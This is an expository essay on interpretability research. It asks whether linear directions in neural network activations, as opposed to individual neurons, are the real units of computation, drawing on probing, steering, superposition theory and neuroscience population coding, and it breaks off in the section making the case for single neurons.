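# Whether learned directions in neural network activations are genuine units of computation

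## Directions, neurons and what would make one a unit of computation

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer transforms the list it receives. Nobody decides in advance what the intermediate lists will represent, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out. Researchers in this field often report that a network represents a concept as a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists reported directions for many concepts, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude of places and political leaning.

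Such a finding does not show whether the network uses the direction. Later layers may use the value along it, or they may ignore it. If they ignore it, an observer with labelled examples may still be able to use the direction to detect the concept, but changing the value along it will not change what the network does.

### Activations, neurons and directions

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one stage of processing an input. A list of d numbers is also a point in a space with d dimensions, one per number. A *direction* is a vector of length one in that space, and the value of an activation along a direction is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. For the activation (2, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), this is 1.2 + 4 = 5.2. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) return the first and second entries. A direction that picks out one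 entry of the activation as the network stores it is a *native axis*.

A typical layer takes weighted sums of the incoming numbers and then passes each sum separately through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A *neuron* is one hidden unit of this kind, with its own nonlinearity. (In a brain, the word means a nerve cell.)

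Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, keep their neurons inside blocks called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the standard block as

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where h is the incoming activation, the W's and b's are learned weights and offsets, and σ is the nonlinearity. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is one neuron. The block adds its result to the *residual stream*, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention, the component that moves information between positions in the text, adds to the same vector. At any depth, then, the residual stream is the initial encoding of the input plus everything that earlier components have added.

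Inside the MLP, σ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the space of neuron activations changes what the block computes. No operation singles out the axes of the residual stream in this way. One could rotate the whole stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the function the network computes. Barez and colleagues call the MLP's axes a privileged basis and the residual stream's a non-privileged one. Each neuron already has its own direction, its native axis, so the dispute is about whether all the other directions can have the same standing.

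Researchers study directions with four main tools. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a concept from activations; neuroscientists call it a linear decoder. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to an activation. *Ablation* removes a component, such as the part of an activation along a direction. An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, replaces part or all of an activation with its value from another input. Unlike probing, the other three tools change the network's state in the middle of a run, and researchers observe the effect on the output.

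### What it takes to be a unit

A *unit of computation* is a part of a network's state that the network's own later operations read or change as one variable, in the causal modelling sense of "variable". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. On this view, explaining what a system computes means naming its variables, stating how each depends on the others, and correctly describing what would happen if one of them took a different value.

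They illustrate the idea with a network small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output depends on whether two comparisons agree: whether x₁ equals x₂, and whether x₃ equals x₄. Two neurons in the first hidden layer handle the comparison of x₁ with x₂:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

The neuron h₁ is 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and h₂ is 1 only in the reverse case. Both are 0 when the inputs match. Neither neuron's value is always enough to tell whether the inputs match. But each neuron in the next layer gives h₁ and h₂ equal weight, so only their sum affects later layers, and it is 0 when the inputs match and 1 when they differ. Swapping the values of h₁ and h₂ would therefore change nothing later in the network.

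For the next layer, then, the pair is one variable. Its direction is the diagonal (1, 1), scaled to length one, which is not a native axis. One step earlier, the ReLU acts on h₁ and h₂ separately, so the natural variables there are the two neurons. Even in a network with only eight hidden neurons, what counts as the unit depends on the operation being considered.

### A concept in two numbers

A still smaller case shows how a direction can look like a unit of computation without being one. Suppose that a concept c is 0 when absent and 1 when present, that the activation is (3c, c), and that the next layer reads only the second number. The activation is therefore either (0, 0) or (3, 1). Consider three directions, the last of them scaled to length one where it matters:

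| Direction | Value along it for c = 0 and c = 1 | What the next layer receives after a move of length 1 along it | What the next layer receives after ablation along it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 and 3 | c, as before | c, as before |
| (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | c + 1 | always 0 |
| (3, 1) | 0 and about 3.16 | about c + 0.32 | always 0 |

All three directions decode c perfectly with a threshold halfway between the two values. The same is true of any direction (a, b) for which 3a + b is not zero, so accuracy gives a researcher no reason to prefer one over another.

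Other common ways of choosing a direction do no better here. Subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it gives a vector along (3, 1), which is also the direction that separates the two cases by the widest margin. This direction is about 72 degrees from (0, 1), and nine tenths of its squared length is in the coordinate that the next layer ignores.

Interventions rule out (1, 0), since moving the state along it changes nothing downstream. They distinguish less clearly between (0, 1) and (3, 1). Adding (3, 1) to an activation without the concept gives exactly the activation the network produces with it, so the next layer responds as if c were 1. Ablating along (3, 1) removes the concept. Both effects come entirely through the second coordinate, so a researcher who ran only these two experiments would be wrong to conclude that the next layer takes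 the dot product with (3, 1), even though moving along it matters.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes *representation vectors* from *probe vectors*. A concept's representation vector, multiplied by the concept's value, is what the concept contributes to the activation. A probe vector is one whose dot product with the activation recovers that value. In the example, the representation vector is (3, 1), and any (a, b) with 3a + b = 1 is an exact probe vector, including (1/3, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.1). The next layer happens to use (0, 1).

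Garg and colleagues show that when a network stores several concepts, reading them out linearly requires each concept's probe vector to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* concepts' representation vectors, though the representation vectors may be strongly correlated with one another. "The direction for c" can therefore mean either the direction in which concept c moves the activation or the direction along which later weights read it. A probe trained by an outside observer adds a third direction.

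### The formation claim and the use claim

Lee and colleagues argue that researchers often conflate two claims. The *formation claim*, which concerns the step from input to activation, is that an observer can read a concept linearly from an activation. The *use claim*, which concerns the step from activation to output, is that later computation depends on what can be read this way.

Their formal version begins by fixing a model M, a location l inside it, a distribution D of inputs, and a feature f. (A feature, for them, is any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate.) The feature comes with a rule y_f(x) that gives the correct value for each input x, a loss ℓ_f that scores errors, and a tolerance ε of zero or more. Write emb(x) for the activation of M at l. The formation claim is true if there exist a matrix W and an offset b such that

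$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}(x)+b,\;y_f(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

In words, some linear readout has an average loss within the tolerance on inputs drawn from D. If the loss is 1 for each wrong classification and 0 otherwise, a tolerance of 0.05 requires at least 95 per cent accuracy.

The use claim also requires specifying an intervention I_f on the activation at l. The model uses the representation if replacing emb(x) with I_f(emb(x)) produces the corresponding counterfactual change in the output. For instance, if the intervention switches a sentence's subject from male to female, the model should write "queen" where it would have written "king".

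Everything should be fixed in advance because results vary with each item. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent. Changing the data can matter as much. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the problems on one test of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") and fewer than 30 per cent on a larger one.

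The definition is an improvement, but it does not by itself settle whether a *particular direction* is a unit of computation, because the formation half requires only that some W exist. In the two-number example, the formation claim is true with zero error, and a W that reads the useless first coordinate establishes it as well as any other.

The use half of the definition depends on which intervention the researcher picks, and the definition does not tie I_f to W. Suppose W reads the first coordinate and I_f replaces the whole activation with one from an input that has the opposite value of c. The output changes as it should, so the representation passes, although the coordinate that W reads does not contribute to the change. A test of one direction has to alter the activation along that direction alone, and (3, 1) would pass even that test.

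There is a related trap in measuring the effect of steering. Lee and colleagues connect measurement to intervention through a short identity: if v is the direction and α the amount of steering, then

$$(h+\alpha v)\cdot v = h\cdot v+\alpha\|v\|^2.$$

Steering along any vector v, even a random one, thus always changes the value along v by a predictable amount. A shift in the probe's reading at the point of steering is therefore not evidence that the network uses v. That evidence has to come from what changes later in the computation.

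### Versions of the linear representation hypothesis

The general claim behind these findings is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Its current popularity dates from Elhage and colleagues (2022). The survey states their claim as "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2025, compared with eleven in 2023.

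Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two readings of the claim that features are directions. The weak reading is that some or many of the features that networks use are directions, and the strong reading is that all or the vast majority are. Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative. Researchers' great success at finding directions does not show that the cases they found are typical of how a network handles information.

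Lee and colleagues word the strong version as a claim about *all* features, so a single counterexample would falsify it. They list several, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Smith's claim about the "vast majority" of features is harder to refute, because one would have to count features, and Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into countable ones. For example, "dog" could be one concept or a compound of all the breeds.

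The weak version, by contrast, cannot be refuted. One sound example is enough to establish it, and a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was never among the "some". Lee and colleagues accept many of the supporting examples but question whether such a claim should be called a hypothesis. They propose making the claim about one named feature in one named setting, so that evidence could show it to be false.

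A third, causal version comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2024). It applies to concepts for which one can form counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen" for gender, and it has three parts:

- the differences between the members of each pair share a subspace;
- a linear probe can measure the concept;
- adding a steering vector changes it.

Each part can fail for a given concept, so this version can be falsified one concept at a time. In Llama 2 7B, Park and colleagues found the linear pattern for gender, translation and the relation of countries to capitals, among others, but not for the relation of parts to wholes.

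Their theory is strongest at the very end of the network, and the reason is instructive. A language model scores each candidate next word by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that word, called the word's unembedding. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total gives the probabilities. When one compares two words the total cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=\mathrm{emb}(x)\cdot\big(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}}\big),$$

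where each u is an unembedding. Here the architecture itself shows which direction matters: the model's relative preference for "queen" over "king" *is* the value along u_queen − u_king, up to scale. No probe needs to discover it.

That argument covers only the last layer, but Lee and colleagues observe that probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. The argument is also hard to extend to concepts without a natural opposite. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that steers a model's output, but the bridge has no counterfactual partner in the way that "king" has "queen".

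### Decodability together with causal efficacy

Neuroscientists faced much the same problem before language models existed, and many have settled on a working standard. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pragmatic view of representation, citing Cao, Poldrack, and Baker and colleagues. On this view, researchers may interpret a pattern of activity as a representation insofar as it combines reliable decodability with causal efficacy, meaning that they can consistently recover the expected information from the pattern and that intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. A good example would be a pattern that accompanies a stimulus and produces the usual response when an experimenter reactivates it without the stimulus.

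The causal half is there for a reason that Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, spell out. They call a neural response *sensitive* to a feature if it carries much of the information about that feature, and *specific* to it if most of the response's own variation reflects the feature. With s for the feature, r for the response, I for mutual information and H for entropy (a measure of uncertainty), they define

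$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}.$$

In the two-number example, if c is equally often 0 and 1, all three quantities are one bit for the first coordinate. The coordinate therefore scores a perfect 1 on both measures, even though the next layer doesn't use it. Pohl and colleagues describe a similar case in biology, where activity spills over into a brain area from a neighbouring one. The area then carries information about the stimulus and even about the animal's response, without helping to process the stimulus or produce the response.

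This is why they treat *functionality*, the downstream use of the response, as a separate dimension and evaluate it causally. Their standard example is an experiment by Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), who electrically stimulated nerve cells in area MT of monkeys' visual cortex. Stimulating cells that responded most strongly to motion in one direction made the monkeys more likely to report seeing motion in that direction.

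Philosophers who write about language models have proposed similar conditions but disagree over the details. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria: activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and misrepresentation must be possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps similar versions of the first two but drops the third. It also objects to tying the criteria to a task, arguing that this makes attributions of representation less general and so less explanatory. The objection has some force, but Harding's caution is also reasonable, because later layers may use a direction in one task and not in another, and an experiment on a single task cannot show whether they use it in others.

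Meeting the pragmatic standard is necessary for being a unit of computation, but not sufficient. The standard excludes (1, 0) but admits both (0, 1) and (3, 1), even though the next layer reads only one of them as a variable. Similarly, one direction in the residual stream steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that this success does not make it the only or complete way the model represents refusal. The standard also doesn't specify what sort of thing should meet it. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, complains that neuroscientists have said a lot about what makes something a representation but rather little about the physical structures that are supposed to do the representing.

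Researchers on artificial networks have proposed several candidates for the unit. Many choose directions, and usually add that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Others defend single neurons. Cammarata (2026), in a proposal that appears in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), attributes much of the apparent jumble in a neuron's responses to repeated generalisation across related patterns. Curves and subspaces of several dimensions are also candidates, and the usual example is the circle formed by representations of the days of the week. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for meaning in single weights instead of activations. Smith raises the possibility that circuits are more basic than features, and that features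 are an occasional by-product of computation that never had to represent its subject explicitly.

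## The case for directions as the units

The case for directions began in neuroscience, where researchers who recorded one nerve cell at a time kept finding cells whose activity was hard to tie to any one thing. Several of them concluded that single cells were the wrong place to look for the variables.

### Reaching movements and the population vector

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained rhesus monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others, placed so that the reaches sampled three-dimensional space at roughly equal angles. They recorded cells in the arm area of motor cortex and found none that fired only for one or two neighbouring directions of movement. For 224 of the 282 cells, the firing rate followed a simple formula:

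$$d(M) = b + k\cos\theta,$$

where M is the movement, θ is the angle between it and the cell's "preferred" direction, b is a baseline and k sets how strongly the rate varies. One cell had b and k both close to 17 impulses per second. It fired about 35 times a second for movements in its preferred direction and hardly at all for the opposite ones. At 17 impulses per second, the movement could have been any of those at right angles to the preferred direction, so this cell alone could not say where the arm was going.

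The population could. Georgopoulos and colleagues gave each cell a vector along its preferred direction C, weighted it by the change in the cell's firing, and added up the results:

$$P(M)=\sum_{i=1}^{224}\big(d_i(M)-b_i\big)\,C_i.$$

This *population vector* pointed in nearly the same direction as the movement. In related experiments with movements in a plane, it pointed towards the coming movement while the monkey was still waiting for the signal to move.

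Each of the population vector's three coordinates is a weighted sum of 224 firing rates (less their baselines), with fixed weights. Up to scale, each coordinate is the population's activity along one direction in a 224-dimensional space, so the vector amounts to three such directions, one for each axis of physical space. Georgopoulos and colleagues (1988) added that the vector is "relatively immune to cell loss". This makes sense because losing one cell removes only one of many terms from each sum.

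The 1986 paper states that for many brain functions "the relevant unit is the neuronal population rather than the individual neuron". Its data strongly support the formation claim but leave the use claim open. The experimenters calculated the vector, and the recordings do not show that the spinal cord or any other part of the monkey also calculates it.

### Mixed selectivity in frontal cortex

Cells in frontal cortex are harder to interpret because each tends to respond to several features of a task at once, which neuroscientists call *mixed selectivity*. This need not stop downstream neurons from recovering each feature. Suppose that one cell's firing rate, relative to its baseline, is motion plus colour, and another's is motion minus colour. Neither rate alone determines either variable, but half their sum is the motion and half their difference is the colour. Motion can therefore be read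 along the direction (1, 1) and colour along (1, −1).

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, found a much messier version of this in two monkeys. The monkeys watched moving, coloured dots, judged either the motion or the colour depending on a cue, and answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers pooled 388 recordings of single cells with 1,014 recordings of small groups of cells, most of them from separate sessions. Individual responses combined the cue, the motion, the colour and the coming choice in nearly every proportion. Some cells responded to only one variable, but they were on a continuum with the rest.

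Mante and colleagues then used linear regression to find an axis in population activity for each of the four variables. The method separated all four in one monkey, but in the other, the patterns for colour and choice were too similar to separate.

The axes also helped researchers study the mechanism. Many had expected the brain to filter out irrelevant evidence, such as colour when the monkey was judging motion, before it reached this region. Mante and colleagues found no sign of this filtering, and looked for an explanation in an artificial recurrent network (one whose activity feeds back into itself) trained on the same task. The network reproduced the main features of the recordings with two structures that exist only at the level of the population. One was an approximate *line attractor*, a line of states where activity can settle, so that position on the line stores the evidence so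 far. The other was a *selection vector*, a direction that determines how far an input pushes the state along that line.

The selection vector is a direction that meets the definition of a unit of computation, because the network's own dynamics depend on the input's value along it. The monkeys' brains may work differently. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, later fitted models to responses from monkeys' prefrontal cortex and found that two mechanisms performed equally well, one in which the context changes the recurrent dynamics and another in which it slightly changes the inputs.

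Mixing may even be useful if it is nonlinear. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, and a later cell should fire when exactly one of them is 1. No threshold on a weighted sum of a and b achieves this. But if the population also contains a cell that fires only when both are 1, so that its rate is ab, then a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The extra cell adds a dimension, which lets a linear readout separate cases it otherwise could not.

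Rigotti and colleagues (2013) estimated how many such groupings neural activity allows by counting the linear classifiers they could train on it. Ebitz and Hayden (2021) report in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* that more of these classifiers worked on correct trials than on error trials, which suggests that activity had fewer dimensions when the animals made errors. They add that noisier activity could also make classifiers fail. The amount of nonlinear mixing is also uncertain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* (2022) found only a limited amount in prefrontal and parietal cortex, though more in prefrontal cortex.

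### The population doctrine

Ebitz and Hayden call the general view the *population doctrine* and define it, crediting Saxena and Cunningham (2019), as the belief that "the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation". The doctrine's closest equivalent to a direction in interpretability research is a *coding dimension*, a direction in the space of firing rates along which activity varies with some task information. Neurons that show no tuning of their own can contribute to a coding dimension.

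Activity along a coding dimension can also predict what an animal is about to do. Cohen and Maunsell (2010) found a dimension for attention in area V4 of visual cortex, and activity along it on a single trial predicted how accurately and how fast the animal would detect a faint visual change. This is better evidence than decoding the stimulus alone because it connects the direction to behaviour, although it is still a correlation.

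Similar patterns appear in people. Weber, Solbakk and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 19 patients with epilepsy for *Ramping dynamics and theta oscillations reflect dissociable signatures during rule-guided human behavior* (2024). Their results suggest that prefrontal activity encodes the current rule and the planned action in different subspaces. The electrodes did not pick up individual cells, so the researchers used high-frequency activity as a proxy for the firing of local populations.

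Even if no single cell is the unit, the population might compute with curved surfaces or with trajectories through its state space rather than with directions. Ebitz and Hayden discuss both alternatives alongside coding dimensions, and note that a coding dimension can shift within a trial. They also caution that although many brain regions carry decodable information about the value of an option, this information may be a by-product of the computations that produce a choice.

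### Why later layers would read directions

Researchers know exactly how each layer of an artificial network computes its output from the previous one, which gives them an argument for directions that neuroscientists can't easily make. As Elhage and colleagues (2022) pointed out, each neuron in the next layer begins by taking the dot product of its weights with the incoming activation. A single neuron can therefore pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction, whereas the network needs more steps to recover a concept it stores nonlinearly.

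In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove that any feature a transformer decodes through a linear interface must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. Attention and the final scoring of words both pass information on through linear maps of this kind. The premise already contains most of the conclusion, because if one fixed weighted sum returns the feature's value in every context, then the relevant information lies along the weights. It is still unknown how many of the features a network uses are decoded this way.

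Saurez and colleagues' experiment is more informative than their theorem. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. In some runs the network reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. In others the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded too. They conclude that directional structure is necessary for a linear readout but optional for a nonlinear one.

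This supports the case for directions at the output and wherever attention moves information, but weakens it for the MLP blocks. The substitute output layer also starts with dot products and then combines them nonlinearly, which was enough to recover answers that a linear probe mostly missed. Every MLP block in an ordinary transformer has the same design. So although a linear code takes the least computation to read with dot products, nonlinear codes can be readable too.

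### More concepts than dimensions

If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 4,000 dimensions could hold at most 4,000 concepts. That seems far too few for a model that can write about so many subjects. Under the *superposition* hypothesis, the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This would work because only a few concepts are relevant to any one input.

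The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The activation is the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The next layer has three neurons, and each takes the dot product with one of the three vectors and applies a ReLU. Any two of the vectors have a dot product of −0.5, so the readings are as follows:

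| Active features | Activation | Three readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| First, and second at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes all of it. Two equally strong features are recovered at half strength, which is still enough to identify them. But a weak feature is lost when a strong one is also active, and when all three are active the activation is the same as when none are. The scheme therefore works only if features are *sparse*, meaning few are active at once.

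How far does this scale? Garg and colleagues give nearly matching upper and lower bounds. Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once, and d the number of dimensions. To read every feature linearly to within a fixed error ε, it is enough to have

$$d = O_\varepsilon(k^2\log m).$$

The construction assigns each feature a unit vector and uses the same vector to read it. If every pair of vectors has a dot product smaller than ε/k, then k active features together disturb a reading by less than ε. Random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have dot products around 1/√d, so d has to be about k²/ε² to meet this condition, and the factor of log m allows for the worst of the many pairs.

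The number of dimensions d that this construction needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features m, so squaring m only doubles d, while doubling the number of features active together, k, quadruples it. Garg and colleagues also prove that any arrangement needs d to be at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), so none can do much better. Giving each readout an offset and a nonlinearity, as a neuron has, doesn't lower this requirement much.

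A classical result in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that a nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions to recover k active features out of m. This grows roughly in proportion to k rather than k². A network that stores its features for linear readout therefore needs more dimensions, but this somewhat reduces the computation needed in later layers.

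These theorems establish that a layer could hold exponentially many features as readable directions, but not that trained networks do so. Defenders of single neurons doubt that superposition explains as much as its proponents think.

### One inner product for reading and steering

On this view, a concept still has two vectors, one along which it moves the activation and one along which later weights read it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows how the two are related at a transformer's output. This relation unifies the three parts of the causal version of the hypothesis: the shared subspace, measurement by a probe, and intervention by steering.

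Their theory depends on which concepts can vary independently. They call two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because the same output can't be changed to both French and Russian.

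If the differences between unembeddings, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all point in the same direction γ, then the dot product of the final activation with γ gives the model's preference within every such pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. A linear probe is meant to measure the same thing, but it can also learn accidental correlations. If French texts were more often about men, a probe for gender might partly detect French.

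Steering a concept requires a vector λ that changes it without disturbing any separable concept. The dot product of λ with the concept's own reading vector γ must therefore be positive, and its dot product with the γ of every separable concept must be zero. In general, λ and γ are different vectors. Suppose that activations have two dimensions and that the output weights read gender along (1, 0) and language along (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises both the gender and language readings by 1. Adding (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the reading vector for gender, raises the gender reading by 1 without changing the language reading.

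Park and colleagues connect the two by changing how one measures angles. A *causal inner product* replaces the ordinary dot product of x and y with xᵀMy, where the matrix M makes the reading vectors of separable concepts orthogonal. In the example,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

does this, since (1, 0) and (1, 1) now have an inner product of zero. And M times (1, 0) is (1, −1), the steering vector for gender, while M times (1, 1) is (0, 1), which changes the language and leaves gender alone. Park and colleagues prove that this holds in general, given enough separable concepts: a causal inner product converts each concept's reading vector into its steering vector. After a suitable change of coordinates the two coincide, and it becomes legitimate to speak of *the* direction for a concept.

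Park and colleagues can choose the inner product's matrix, M, because training does not determine an inner product. Multiplying every unembedding by an invertible matrix and the activations by its inverse transpose would leave every probability the same but change the ordinary angles between concepts. They estimate M from the model's unembeddings, assuming that a randomly drawn vocabulary word's value for one concept is uncorrelated with its value for a separable concept.

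The theory is elegant, but like the formula for "queen" and "king" that it generalises, it covers only the last layer. Lee and colleagues stress that researchers who use it to justify claims about earlier layers go beyond what Park and colleagues proved.

The experimental evidence is also limited. In Llama 2, separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product, as the theory predicts, but unrelated vectors are usually nearly orthogonal too. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Lee and colleagues cite Golechha and Nandi (2024), who observed that even random concepts can appear orthogonal in this way. Later work showed that whitening, a rescaling that removes correlations between coordinates, can produce the same result without any causal separability. High-dimensional spaces have room for huge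 numbers of nearly orthogonal directions, which makes superposition possible but also makes near-orthogonality weak evidence that two directions are meaningful.

### Word analogies and the relations that fail them

Before transformers, word vectors provided the best-known evidence for linear structure. Mikolov and colleagues (2013) found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". One can test this by completing the analogy "man is to woman as king is to what?" The predicted answer is the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the vector for "woman" minus "man" plus "king".

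GloVe solved most of one such test but under 30 per cent of a larger one. Even the lower score is far above chance, since the right answer is one word in a large vocabulary, but it shows that not every relation one can name appears as a constant offset between vectors.

Work by Merullo and colleagues (2025) may explain some of this unevenness. According to Lee and colleagues, the study found linear representations in two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, for relations whose members often occur together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for relations whose members rarely do, such as companies and their chief executives. Directions therefore seem to form only when the training data contain enough examples, which is a problem for the claim that *all* features are directions. But the finding helps defenders of the weaker claim, who can use it to predict where directions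 should be present or absent.

### Reading and steering in the middle layers

The most famous demonstration of a direction at work inside a language model dates from 2024, when Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current model. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.) One of the directions corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing the activation's value along it made the model write about the bridge. Others corresponded to security vulnerabilities in code, sycophancy and deception. The result persuaded many people that directions could be used to control a model's behaviour, although sparse autoencoders have not consistently beaten simpler linear methods at detecting concepts.

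Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, using facts such as "Osaka is part of Japan" in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They approximated the model's own step from "Osaka" to "Japan" with a linear map, rather than starting by training a classifier. They built the map by averaging the derivatives of that step over many examples, then ran it backwards to get a direction for "part of Japan".

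They tested each direction in two ways. In the reading test, they checked whether an item's activation had its largest dot product with the direction for the correct parent. In the steering test, they took a prompt such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France from the activation of "Paris", added the direction for Germany, and checked whether the model now gave Germany a higher probability than France. They took the test items from branches of the hierarchy not used to fit the maps. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

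For comparison they trained an ordinary linear classifier, a support vector machine, and gave it the advantage of seeing some of the test data. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B, as fractions of items, were:

| Domain | Reading, classifier | Reading, linear map | Steering, classifier | Steering, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
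| People | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

For people and for organisms, directions taken from the model's own computation changed its answers about twice as often as directions taken from a classifier. This gap is more informative than any single score. One would expect it if the classifier's directions lay partly along coordinates that predict the answer but later layers don't use, like the first coordinate in the two-number example.

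Steering often failed, even though the test Sakata and colleagues used was not very demanding. They edited the activation at every layer and counted any reversal of the two probabilities as a success. Steering switched Hank Aaron's sport from baseball to soccer, but it failed to switch LeBron James's from basketball to tennis. On items that all four models could answer, steering in the largest model, Qwen3 14B, succeeded for only 12 per cent of organisms, although its reading score for them was 80 per cent.

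Each parent concept has its own direction, but the hierarchy as a whole does not lie along a single one. The information needed to recover and change the relations in the hierarchy filled some 150 to 250 of the 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions in each model's activations, and this subspace tended to differ from one domain to the next.

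## The case for individual neurons as the units

Much of the evidence for directions comes from places where the native axes have no special role, such as the residual stream. Defenders of single neurons start from the fact that these axes do have a special role inside an MLP block, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

### A separate nonlinearity for each neuron

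Suppose that the weighted sums arriving at two neurons are 1 and −1. ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). To see what would happen if the ReLUs acted along axes at 45 degrees to these, one can rotate the point by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back:

$$(1,-1)\;\xrightarrow{\text{rotate}}\;(\sqrt2,\,0)\;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\;(\sqrt2,\,0)\;\xrightarrow{\text{rotate back}}\;(1,-1).$$

This time the point comes back unchanged because the rotation put it on the positive half of an axis, where ReLU doesn't change it. Later weights can undo a rotation of the residual stream, but in the MLP, ReLU acts between the rotation and its inverse, so they no longer cancel.

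Apart from special cases, only two kinds of change to the neurons preserve a ReLU layer's function. One can reorder the neurons, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights and offset by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Both changes preserve the set of native axes, the directions that correspond to single neurons. Training could therefore have ordered or scaled the neurons differently without changing what the network does, but mixing them would have changed it.

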